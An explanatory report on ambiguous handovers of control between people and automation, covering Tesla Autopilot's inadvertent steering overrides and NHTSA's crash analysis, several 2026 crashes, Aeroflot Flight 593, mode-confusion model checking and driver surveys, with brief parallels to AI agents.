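# Ambiguous Transfers of Control Between Humans and AI Agents

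## What it means to hold control, and how control changes hands

When a machine can do part of a task that a person used to do alone, the two need a way to pass the task back and forth. Researchers who study driving automation call each handoff a transition, or transfer, of control. Most are uneventful. For example, a driver presses a button, the car begins to steer, and the driver takes the wheel again some miles later. Problems arise when control moves and someone doesn't notice, or when a person thinks it has moved and it hasn't. The same problems now arise with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on people's computers and accounts.

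Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers American football team, may have been through such a transfer on 14 July 2026, but weeks later he still could not tell whether he had. He was driving a 2023 Tesla Model S along Alma Street in Palo Alto, California, when his phone slid off his lap. DeMattia's *'It's Always Your Fault'* recounts that when he looked for it, the car veered into oncoming traffic and hit a Mercedes. Shanahan said he was going 20 miles an hour and took his eyes off the road "for two seconds", according to AP's *49ers' Shanahan takes blame for crash that left him with concussion* (2026). He suffered a concussion and broke his nose, several ribs and his left hand. The other driver had minor injuries according to AP and none according to DeMattia. Police did not cite Shanahan, and a spokesperson attributed this to an officer's discretion, according to ESPN's *Police*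 (2026).

On 8 August Shanahan added that he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. He did not know what had happened to it when he turned round: "Whether it malfunctioned or whether I knocked it off?" His words support the conclusion that he had switched Autopilot on and believed it was still on. NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026) took them to mean that the car was driving itself at the moment of the crash. They don't support that, because if he had knocked Autopilot off, nothing was steering the car.

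### Authority, ability, responsibility and belief

In research on driver automation, having control means influencing a situation so that it develops as the controlling party prefers. This requires a loop of perceiving, choosing an action, acting, and perceiving the result. A driver who looks away breaks the loop by no longer watching the road, even with both hands on the wheel.

Authority is a matter of whose inputs count. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give a common way of writing it for systems that blend the two parties' inputs:

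$$u_s = \lambda u_h + (1-\lambda)u_c$$

Here $u_h$ is the driver's input, $u_c$ is the automation's, and $u_s$ is the input that reaches the vehicle. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the automation has all the control authority, to 1, where the driver has all of it. People can also divide authority by subtask, as when adaptive cruise control manages the speed while the driver steers. The right to change how authority is divided is another kind of authority. A driver who can cancel the automation at any moment has that right even while $\lambda$ is 0.

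Ability means having the skill, time and information to perceive, decide and act properly. Responsibility covers both the duty assigned in advance and the blame afterwards. In a fair design, each party has authority only over what it can handle, and responsibility only for what it has authority over. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) adds autonomy and accountability to ability, authority and responsibility.

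People act on their belief about who is in control, which is separate from all of this. Shanahan kept the authority to override his car throughout, but for about two seconds he had almost no ability to use it. He fully accepted responsibility ("it is always your fault"). He also believed that Autopilot was driving, and said he had "zero worries". Nobody has publicly established who actually had control authority.

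### Level 2, Level 3 and AI agents

Engineers sort driving automation into levels by the roles that the driver and the system are supposed to play. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases those roles on the system's design, so a Level 2 car does not become a Level 3 car when its driver falls asleep.

At Level 2, the automation steers and manages speed while the driver supervises constantly. DeMattia places Autopilot at this level. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the approval rules for such systems in the EU and some other countries, though not in the United States. Under these rules, only the driver is in charge of the vehicle and responsibility never transfers, even though physical control does, since software is turning the wheel. The regulation acknowledges that as such a system improves, its driver is likely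 to supervise it less and may even mistake it for full automation.

At Level 3 the driver does not have to watch but must take over when asked. An early example is the automated lane keeping system, which drives on motorway-type roads. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the system as being "in primary control of the vehicle". The UN rules for these systems, as hosted by MarkLines, require the automation to manage every situation, including its own failures, and to be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. The driver may override it at any time. Mercedes received approval for a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021.

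Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between these two levels and use Autopilot as an example of a system in it. The valley is probably unsafe because a car in it drives well enough for people to stop watching, but not well enough for that to be safe. The argument over responsibility also continues at the higher levels. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

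An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools, over many steps, to reach a goal a person has set. It might rewrite a program, fill in forms in a browser or answer email. Its authority comes from its settings and the accounts it can access. This authority is again separate from ability, since an agent with a company's payment login can spend money whether or not it can recognise a forged invoice.

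### The steps of a transfer

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* defines a transition as the process of changing from one driving state to another, including changes in who is monitoring as well as who is steering. By that definition, Shanahan's turn towards the phone was already a transition, regardless of what Autopilot did. In *Interrupted by my car?*, Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues divide the process into ten stages, from the alert that interrupts a driver's email to the driver's return to it. They argue that a transfer should not be treated as a single event, because people go back and forth between driving and the other task before they settle on one.

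In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that researchers use "take-over" and "handover" inconsistently, sometimes for different things and sometimes as synonyms. They propose that both happen in every transfer, since one party gives up control while the other takes it. They call the party that asks for the change the initiator and the party that gets the request the receiver. A simpler convention uses "handover" when the person passes control to the automation and "takeover" when control passes back to the person.

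A complete transfer, pieced together from these accounts, has seven steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. The trigger is whatever makes a transfer necessary or desirable: roadworks ahead, a failing sensor, a driver who would rather drive. It fails when it is accidental, as when a knee against the wheel has the effect of a decision. It also fails when the system reaches a limit that its sensors cannot detect.
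2. The initiator then signals the change. The failure is silence, where control moves and nothing marks the moment. The UN lane-keeping rules go beyond a chime or a light: when the system asks the driver to take over, it must also shut off whatever the driver was doing on the car's own screens.
3. Receipt means that the signal gets through. Drivers overlook visual alerts and miss audible ones under loud music. Janssen and colleagues also cite brain studies in which people responded less to unexpected sounds while driving or while an automated car drove them. A log entry showing that the alert sounded is therefore weak evidence that anyone took it in.
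4. Readiness is the receiver's ability to do the job now. In one scenario that Janssen and colleagues sketch, a driver gets ten seconds' warning of roadworks, drops a tablet, presses the button to take control, and then fails to notice that two lanes are merging. The signal arrived and the driver obeyed it. The failure was an unready receiver, and sensors are poor at catching it: UNECE concedes that driver monitoring can't directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road.
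5. By accepting, the receiver confirms having control. Most of the studies that Maggi and colleagues reviewed infer acceptance from a steering or braking input above some threshold. A startled grab at the wheel could pass that test, which would make it a false acceptance.
6. The old holder releases control. If it lets go too early there is a gap, and if it lets go too late the two parties interfere with each other. In the usual sequence for a takeover, as Maggi and colleagues set it out, the automation switches off at the driver's first significant input, while the transfer ends only once the driver has stabilised the car. For a while, then, the driver is alone at the wheel and not yet steady.
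7. A record fixes who had control and when. It can be missing or wrong. Early public accounts of the Palo Alto crash blamed the Mercedes driver for an unsafe turn, until Shanahan told reporters, "I hit her."

The list fits a takeover that the automation requests. When the driver initiates the takeover, a single movement can complete several steps. UNECE defines a driver override as any use of the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering to intervene temporarily in what the system is doing. Pressing the brake can therefore serve as signal, acceptance and release together. This is the right design for an emergency, because asking for confirmation would delay the stop, but it may leave no step at which the system could distinguish a deliberate takeover from an accidental one.

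### Actual and believed control

Any of these failures can leave a person with a wrong belief about who is driving, which later research treats as a form of mode confusion. There are four cases, depending on who is driving and who the person believes is driving.

| | Person believes the automation has control | Person believes they have control |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation has control** | Belief is correct. The person supervises, or at Level 3 may do something else. | Both are acting. The person's inputs compete with the automation's. |
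| **Person has control** | Nobody is in control. The person waits for the automation to act, and it has stopped. | Belief is correct. The person drives, or does the task, unaided. |

The equation for shared authority shows the danger in the lower left cell. If the automation has switched off, $\lambda$ is 1 and only the driver's input counts. If the driver is groping for a phone, that input is zero, and so is $u_s$, however well the automation would have steered. At 20 miles an hour a car covers about 18 metres in two seconds. If it is pointing five degrees off its lane, it drifts about a metre and a half sideways in that time, enough to cross the centre line on an ordinary street. If Shanahan did knock Autopilot off, this was his situation. If it malfunctioned while still engaged, his belief was correct and he was in the upper left cell, where the fault was that nobody was supervising.

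In the upper right cell there is too much input. Suppose a driver steers ten degrees left around an obstacle while the automation steers ten degrees right, and the system weights them equally. The two inputs cancel out and the car goes straight, which neither intended. In cars this is usually an easier problem than a gap in control, because the driver can feel the wheel resist, which doesn't happen in a gap, and the system can settle the conflict by yielding.

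That ranking may not carry over to AI agents. Suppose a person who thinks an agent has stopped pays an invoice by hand, and the agent, still running, pays it again. The person could not feel the agent acting. The gap can occur with agents too, as when a person goes home believing that an agent is monitoring a software release, but the agent paused an hour ago to wait for an approval.

Placing a real case in the table requires two separate findings, and investigators often have only one. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US accident investigator, reports that a Tesla Model 3 left a street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house on 19 June 2026. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that investigators found a human had been steering. That finding settles the row, at least for steering, but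 the column depends on what the driver believed at the time, which steering data alone cannot show.

Control can also fall into both rows at once. Under the UNECE definitions, a Level 2 system that loses only its steering, or only its speed control, drops to Level 1. The definitions also count a system as "on" when it is in stand-by and producing no output, so a driver who knows only that the system is on does not know whether it is steering. If the car stops steering but still holds its speed, a driver looking at the floor may feel no difference.

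## How drivers switch automation off without knowing it

A Level 2 car can stop steering and still hold its speed because its automation is usually two separate systems. On a Tesla, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and slows for the vehicle in front, while Autosteer keeps the car between the lane markings. Tesla calls the combination Autopilot. A driver can accidentally switch off one system and leave the other running. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed a long investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributed 111 crashes to this.

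### What each input cancels

The brake is the simplest case. Touching it switches the whole system off, and even "barely tapping" the pedal is enough, according to a Tesla owner quoted in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026). Because cruise control also switches off, the car slows, so the driver can at least feel that something has changed.

Pressing the accelerator usually overrides the automation's control of speed without switching anything off. With ordinary cruise control, the car goes above its set speed while the driver presses the pedal, and cruise control resumes when the driver lifts off. On a Level 2 system, the driver may therefore control the speed while the software still steers. The driver was pressing the accelerator in this way in the fatal 2019 crash at Key Largo, Florida.

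Steering input is where the silent cases come from. On a Tesla with the older Autopilot settings, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. A hand, elbow or knee twists the wheel. A sensor measures the torque, or twisting force, in newton metres (N m).
2. While the torque is small, Autosteer keeps steering and resists it. The car also treats a light, steady torque as evidence that the driver's hands are on the wheel.
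3. When the torque passes a set threshold, Autosteer switches off. In the notation for shared authority, the driver's weight $\lambda$ for steering jumps from 0 to 1.
4. Cruise control stays on, so the car holds its speed and its distance from the vehicle in front.
5. If the driver doesn't steer now, nothing does, and the car keeps whatever heading the twist gave it.

The fifth step can happen quickly. At 65 miles an hour, a heading error of one degree moves a car sideways by half a metre a second, so it can cross the line of a typical US motorway lane in under two seconds.

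### The 111 crashes

NHTSA's analysis covers crashes from January 2018 to August 2023, before Tesla changed the system. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or just before. They excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot turned out to be irrelevant to the crash. The other 467 fell into three groups, which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down by severity.

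| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Injuries (detailed sample only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | 49 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 | 3 |
| Inadvertent steering override, cruise control still on | 111 | 0 | 1 |

Inadvertent override accounts for 12% of the crashes reviewed and 24% of those that investigators kept. None of these override crashes was fatal, and they typically involved a single car leaving the road.

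The evidence is uneven. Investigators used onboard video, event recorders and data logs for 446 of the 956 crashes, including 55 of the override cases. The other 56 override cases come from a later batch, for which NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. Of the 55 better-documented override crashes, 43 (78%) came less than five seconds after the override, a share NHTSA describes as "almost all".

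A five-second interval before the crash is consistent with a driver not knowing that Autosteer is off, but it doesn't prove it. An attentive driver who swerved on purpose and lost control would also crash within seconds. The logs record torque and mode, so investigators had to infer what the driver believed from those records and from signs of inattention. The analysis appropriately states only that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated" Autosteer. The closing document omits the "may" and states that drivers in the same cases disengaged it inadvertently.

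The sample also includes only crashes. It leaves out drivers who knock Autosteer off, notice and steer back into the lane, so the 43 short intervals can't show how often an accidental override leads to a crash. Nor can anyone convert the 111 crashes into a rate per mile, because Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. Its cars need a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to report one, and the company mostly receives data only when an airbag or a similar device fires. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to US police. If override crashes are mostly mild, as the injury count suggests, the reporting system may miss a larger share of them than of head-on collisions.

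Comparing Tesla with other makers is difficult for the opposite reason. Most of the companies that NHTSA questioned learned about crashes mainly when customers filed claims, so Tesla's cars could look worse just because its telemetry caught more crashes. NHTSA therefore examined the crashes themselves and tested rival systems on the road instead of relying on report counts alone.

### What drivers report

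Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Tesla owners. One, who drove a Model Y, said that most of his transitions of control were accidental. He would brake by reflex when heading into a corner, and the system would shut off. These interviews can't establish how often accidental takeovers happen.

He had trouble with the wheel too. The car needed some pressure on the wheel to detect him, so he rested his elbow on the armrest to keep the tension constant. If he flinched, he gripped the wheel, and the car treated the grip as a takeover: "Oh, I didn't want it." Perry and Ammari blame a mismatch between a system that is either on or off and drivers' habit of making small, continuous adjustments. That seems right, and the torque sensor makes it worse, because the driver has to twist the wheel hard enough to show he is there but not so hard that he takes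 over.

In these stories, though, the driver noticed the change, was annoyed and switched the system back on. In the dangerous cases in the crash files, the driver probably felt nothing. Drivers can't report such a disengagement in an interview unless they learned of it afterward, from a crash or from somebody who showed them the log.

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), a larger study with the same limitation, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users, 91% of them men. Most of the disengagements they described were deliberate. Drivers took over because they expected the car to fail, because it steered erratically or braked for no reason, because a passenger was uneasy, or because its behaviour in front of other road users embarrassed them. Some just liked driving. The interviewers asked, "Do you disengage Autopilot and FSD Beta? Why/why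 not?", which invites people to give reasons and so tends to leave out accidental disengagements.

At least five mentions in the study concerned "random disengagements", in which the system switched off and the driver didn't know why. Nordhoff and De Winter list these as initiated by the system, but the driver may have caused some of them. A person who doesn't notice his knee against the wheel would also report that Autopilot quit for no reason. Only vehicle logs could distinguish the two cases, and drivers generally don't see them. Just one of the people whom Perry and Ammari interviewed shared any logs, and she could do so because California law let her request her data.

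### The crash in Katy, Texas

Logs alone would not settle every case. The Tesla that hit the house in Katy, killing a 76-year-old woman, had Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This is a more capable Level 2 system than Autopilot and also works on ordinary streets. Condon reported that the driver told police the software was on. According to the NTSB's preliminary notice, he had engaged it but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it went straight through a junction where it had to turn.

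Both accounts can be true. Pressing the accelerator overrides the automation without necessarily ending the mode, so a driver who set the speed can still say accurately that self-driving was on. The headline on Condon's story, about a human steering, goes further than the notice, which establishes who controlled the speed with the accelerator but not who or what was steering.

It also leaves open why the pedal went down. ABC11's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) describes court records containing allegations that no court has tested. According to the records, the driver told investigators that he "passed out" and that the last thing he remembered was driving on a highway with self-driving on. Tests for seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol and street drugs came back negative. The records allege that the pedal was fully down within six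 seconds, that he never touched the brake, and that the car had no mechanical fault. They also cite searches on his phone about the software being too timid.

Nothing published so far supports attributing this crash to mode confusion. A driver who thought the software was in charge would have had no obvious reason to floor the accelerator. If he was unconscious, he held no belief about who was driving. He might have mistaken one pedal for the other or wanted to go faster, and the searches are weak evidence of what he was thinking at that moment. Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July. He had not entered a plea by 16 July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and the NTSB had yet to determine a probable cause.

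### Where to set the threshold

The designer has to choose how much torque on the steering wheel makes the system give up control. If the threshold is low, a driver can take control by accidentally bumping the wheel with an elbow, but if it is high, a driver who wants control has to force the wheel. No threshold reliably separates accidental inputs from deliberate ones, because a heavy knee can twist the wheel harder than a gentle, intended correction.

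A small model makes the trade-off concrete. *All of the numbers in it are invented.* Suppose that in a month of driving the wheel receives 200 accidental pushes and 50 deliberate ones. The peak torque of an accidental push, $A$, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 N m and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a deliberate push, $D$, the mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation 0.8. If the system yields at a threshold $\theta$, then the expected numbers of errors are

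$$\text{accidental takeovers} = 200\,P(A>\theta), \qquad \text{resisted takeovers} = 50\,P(D<\theta)$$

where a resisted takeover means that the driver's first push fails to free the wheel.

| Invented threshold | Accidental takeovers a month | Resisted takeovers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 N m | 100 | 1 or 2 |
| 2.0 N m | 32 | 5 |
| 2.5 N m | 5 | 13 |
| 3.0 N m | fewer than 1 | 25 |

No row is free of errors, so the choice depends on how bad each kind is. Call the cost of an accidental takeover $c_a$ and the cost of a resisted one $c_d$. The total to minimise is

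$$C(\theta) = 200\,c_a\,P(A>\theta) + 50\,c_d\,P(D<\theta)$$

If an accidental takeover and a resisted takeover are equally bad, 2.5 N m is the best of the four thresholds. If a resisted takeover is ten times as bad, for example because drivers mostly grab the wheel to avoid hitting someone, 2.0 N m is best, and the designer has to accept 32 accidental takeovers a month.

But $c_a$ depends on how soon the driver notices an accidental takeover. One that he notices at once is a nuisance, like the ones in the interviews, while one that he doesn't notice can put the car in a ditch. A designer who makes the change impossible to miss lowers $c_a$ and can then set a lower threshold, which also helps the driver in an emergency. The right torque therefore depends partly on what happens in the second after the system disengages.

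### The recall and its remedy for mode confusion

Tesla's December 2023 recall, number 23V838, covered about two million cars and had five parts, most of them about keeping drivers attentive. To address mode confusion, Tesla added a way to start Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk instead of two. The number of pulls determines what stays on after the driver overrides the steering. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains that with single-pull activation on, an accidental steering override cancels cruise control along with Autosteer. The car then slows noticeably, which is meant to alert the driver that he must steer.

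Slowing the car is a sensible signal because a driver who is looking at the floor can miss an icon but will probably feel the car slow down, and the lower speed gives him a little more time. But drivers in both interview studies complained of phantom braking, in which the car brakes sharply for no visible reason. Someone used to that might take the slowdown for another false alarm and wrongly assume the system is still steering. In dense traffic, an unexpected slowdown also bothers the driver behind.

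A more basic objection is that most owners had to find the remedy and turn it on. The setting was off by default in cars that received the recall as an update, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while the car was moving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what kind of remedy doesn't get switched on when Krisher (2024) interviewed him for *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*. Some drivers want cruise control without steering, which is a reason to offer the choice, but it's harder to defend making the more confusing setting the default.

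NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a follow-up query, RQ24009, the day the main investigation closed. By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and five of them appeared to involve inadvertent steering overrides. That quarter is about the same share as before the recall. We can conclude very little from this, because five crashes are so few and the published count doesn't show whether any of the five drivers had turned single-pull on.

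There is little public record of the query after 2024. Investigators asked Tesla for weekly counts of cars with the setting active and for its reasons for leaving the setting off. Tesla's first response, on 1 July 2024, is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). A later notice from NHTSA (2024) gave the company until 4 September to send attachments on a different question. There seems to be no public closing report as of December 2026, so the query may still be open.

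NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, as remedied. A car counts as remedied whether or not its owner ever turned the setting on.

### Suspending, sharing and confirming

In the rival Level 2 cars that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver steered and resumed without further action. NHTSA preferred this to Tesla's approach, in which the wheel resists and Autosteer then switches off, because drivers who lose the system whenever they steer have a reason to stop steering. Pausing should also help when a driver bumps the wheel by accident. If lane centring resumed one second after the contact ended, a car drifting at half a metre a second would still be in its lane. This benefit is an extrapolation, since NHTSA did not test whether pausing would have prevented any of the 111 crashes.

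The drawback of pausing automated steering, rather than switching it off, is that each nudge of the wheel changes control twice instead of once, and the driver may notice neither change. This is usually harmless. But a driver who has learned that the steering always comes back is poorly prepared when it doesn't, perhaps because the lane markings have worn away. A driver who meant to take over for good may also find the car steering again.

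Shared control avoids the jump because the driver and the automation both apply torque to the wheel all the time, and each can feel or measure the other's. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared control with traded control, in which one party steers at a time. The 24 participants sat in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology and overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, with no pedals. In traded control, any torque above 0.2 N m gave the driver full authority. The automation began to take authority back gradually once the torque had stayed below that level for a second. In every automated run, the car set a course towards a motorcyclist without alerting the driver, and only the driver could prevent the collision.

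Drivers reacted much faster under shared control than under traded control (by 1.33 standard deviations), and their peak steering effort was lower. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they measured the time until the driver's torque first conflicted with the automation's, and under traded control, they measured the time until authority switched. Drivers also kept a somewhat larger safety margin to the motorcyclist under shared control (by 0.35 standard deviations), and that result doesn't depend on how reaction time was measured.

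The participants were also aged 23 to 36, came from a university community and had heard in advance that the automation might fail, so they were unlike a tired commuter who has owned the car for years. George and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers. They also left out the warnings that a good traded-control system would give.

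A drawback of shared control is that the driver has to work against the automation whenever it is wrong. Participants felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, and the more their torque conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood their intentions. Sharing also makes it harder to tell who is in control. Under traded control, either the driver or the automation is in control at any moment, even if the driver is wrong about which. When both are always steering a little, there may be no single party in control, and a driver might not notice if the automation's share faded.

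A stricter option is to require the driver to switch automation off deliberately, for example by pressing two buttons at once. An elbow or a knee is very unlikely to do that, so accidental takeovers would almost disappear. None of the crash or simulator evidence above tests this design. Its drawback is that a driver who sees a child step into the road will turn the wheel rather than look for buttons, and at 65 miles an hour the car travels 29 metres during one second of searching.

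Drivers therefore need a way to take control besides the buttons. In a workable design, a firm turn of the wheel would override the automation for as long as the driver kept it up, and only the buttons would end the mode. An accidental push on the wheel would then interrupt the automated steering briefly instead of switching the system off. The designer would still have to decide how much force triggers the override and what the car does when the driver stops applying it. If the car resumes steering, a driver who swerved and believes he has switched the system off will feel the wheel start to turn by itself.

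## Why a change of control goes unnoticed

A driver who fights a wheel that has started turning by itself would be acting sensibly if the car were in manual mode, but he is mistaken about which mode it is in. This false belief is called mode confusion, and psychologists call the resulting action a mode error. In a mode error, someone carries out an intention in a way that suits one mode of a device while the device is in another. Early research on mode errors dealt mostly with simple machines such as word processors, where the same key might type a letter in one mode and delete a line in another.

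A simple word processor changes mode only when the user presses something. By the early 1990s, the automation in airliners could change mode without a command, for example on reaching a preset altitude. Pilots could then make mistakes by doing nothing, because they didn't know they needed to act. Avoiding this requires what researchers call mode awareness, the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

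Experienced people have proved poor at noticing when automation is in control. In one simulator experiment, twenty airline pilots had to abort a takeoff, and 65% of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he was just following the standard procedure. A few pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge during the aborted takeoff. Later in the same flight, the guidance signal for the final descent failed and its symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

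These results point to two separate causes. The pilots did not fully understand how the automation worked, and the automation did not clearly show them what it was doing. Both contributed to a crash in 1994.

### Aeroflot Flight 593

An Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong crashed in Siberia on 23 March 1994, local time, killing all 75 people on board (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994*). The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) dates the crash to 22 March because it uses universal time. The investigators reconstructed the flight using the data and voice recorders, simulator runs, and test flights.

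The relief captain, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, had let his 15-year-old son Eldar sit in the left-hand pilot's seat while the autopilot was flying. Kudrinsky turned the plane by dialling new headings into the autopilot, and told Eldar that he could move the control wheel. As the autopilot moved to level the wings again, Eldar and the co-pilot, Igor Piskarev, were both holding their wheels slightly to the right. When their combined force reached 11 to 13 kilograms, a safety mechanism uncoupled the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that bank the plane.

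The autopilot stayed on and kept holding the altitude, but control of the bank had passed to two people who didn't know they had it. No light or alarm signaled the change, and the displays still showed the mode the crew had selected earlier.

At first the plane rolled too slowly for anyone to feel it. Eleven seconds after the mechanism began to release, Eldar asked, "Why is it turning?" The pilots in the cockpit looked for an explanation for the turn and settled on a holding pattern, the loop that a plane flies while it waits. This was a reasonable guess given their belief that the autopilot was steering. Thirteen seconds later the bank passed 45 degrees, the operating limit.

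The autopilot still controlled pitch, and to hold altitude as the bank steepened, it raised the nose until the wings began to stall. A warning that the autopilot was off sounded only when it released pitch control too, about 40 seconds after it had released roll control. The plane hit the ground less than two minutes later.

Investigators thought Piskarev would certainly have felt the release if he had been the only one holding a wheel. With two people holding on, each felt only part of the force, and he could attribute any change to the boy. Kudrinsky was out of his seat and talking to his daughter. Perhaps neither pilot knew how the mechanism worked, since the manual and their training did not cover it properly.

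The missing warning explains only part of the disaster. The Russian Ministry of Transport lists Kudrinsky's decision to let his son fly as the first cause, and it also faults the crew's attempts to recover. But it found that a proper warning could have let the crew detect the disconnection in time, and that an airworthiness standard already called for one wherever a pilot might change the mode by accident. Much as in a Tesla steering override, a push on the wheel turned off half of the automation, and the half that remained made everything seem normal.

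### Two diagrams that drift apart

Computer scientists can search for such traps before anyone flies the plane. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the machine and the operator's mental model as state diagrams, which list the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A program then applies the same events to both diagrams, in every possible order, and reports any sequence after which they disagree. Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion similarly, as a machine's observed behaviour getting out of sync with the user's mental model of it.

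Rushby's example comes from a NASA simulator study. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed "altitude capture", which makes the autopilot level off at a chosen height. As the plane got close, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, now with capture disarmed, and the plane went through 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. Capture had armed, but the only sign that it had since disarmed was a label that went blank.

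Rushby gives the pilot a simple mental model, in which capture stays on until the plane reaches its altitude. The two diagrams agree as long as

$$\text{pilot believes capture is on} \iff \text{capture is armed, or the levelling-off mode is active}$$

The captain's adjustment makes the right-hand side false while the left stays true. When Rushby ran the check, the program found a violation. He built the machine's diagram to illustrate the method and does not vouch that it accurately describes the real autopilot.

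The same analysis applies to a car with three modes: manual, cruise only, and cruise plus steering. A pair of letters represents each mode. The first letter shows who controls the speed and the second shows who steers, with *D* for the driver and *A* for the automation.

$$\text{manual}=(D,D)\qquad \text{cruise only}=(A,D)\qquad \text{cruise plus steering}=(A,A)$$

The user knows only two states:

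$$\text{off}=(D,D)\qquad \text{on}=(A,A)$$

He knows that a button switches the system on and that the brake switches it off. He doesn't know that turning the wheel stops the automated steering and leaves cruise control running. A short drive then goes like this:

| Event | Car's mode | User's belief | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive begins | Manual (D,D) | Off (D,D) | Yes |
| Driver presses the button | Cruise plus steering (A,A) | On (A,A) | Yes |
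| Driver's knee turns the wheel | Cruise only (A,D) | On (A,A) | No: he thinks the car is steering |
| Driver taps the brake | Manual (D,D) | Off (D,D) | Yes |

Confusion is possible if any sequence of events leads to a mismatch, and here two events are enough. The last row also suggests that drivers may not learn from such episodes because braking brings the two diagrams back into agreement. If the driver's hands happened to keep the car straight until then, he has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

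Suppose instead that the user thinks any turn of the wheel switches everything off. He is then right that he controls the steering but wrong that he controls the speed, which cruise control still holds. Because he thinks the system can only be "on" or "off", he cannot be right about cruise-only mode however closely he watches the dashboard, and a light that shows only "on" would not correct this.

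A driver who knows all three modes can still miss a change between them, for example if he doesn't notice his knee against the wheel. Training can correct a misunderstanding of the modes, but a driver who misses the change needs a signal. The designer can also remove the intermediate mode, so that turning the wheel switches the car straight to manual. Tesla's single-pull setting does roughly this. The driver may still miss the change, but "on" and "off" now describe every mode the car can be in.

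The method finds possible confusions but can't estimate how often they happen. It also depends on the analyst's guess about what operators believe. Rushby accepts this and suggests taking plausible mental models from training materials or human factors specialists. There is some direct evidence for drivers.

### What drivers expect

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 drivers online, most of them in the United States and Britain. Respondents imagined using an automated car and then braking, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator. They said who would mainly control the speed, the distance to the car in front and the steering after each action. The researchers compared the answers for Level 2 automation with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands.

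| Driver's action at Level 2 | Expect the driver to control speed | Expect the driver to steer | What the nine cars do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87% | 77% | All stop controlling speed; the effect on steering varies |
| Turns the wheel | 46% | 94% | All keep controlling speed; five stop steering |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 44% | About half keep speed control engaged |

Respondents were sure of their answers, with fewer than 3% on average choosing "I don't know". But they split almost evenly on who controls the speed after the driver turns the wheel, and 46% said the driver does, which was wrong for all nine cars. That error matters when a driver accidentally turns off the automated steering. If he expects the speed control to turn off too, a steady speed will seem to confirm that the car is still steering.

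The survey has some weaknesses. Only 229 of the respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Respondents could also interpret "mainly" differently, since many lane-keeping systems only assist with the steering, and a driver using one could fairly say that he mainly steers. The questions were about interventions that respondents knew they had made, so the answers show what people understand about the modes, but not whether they would notice an accidental change.

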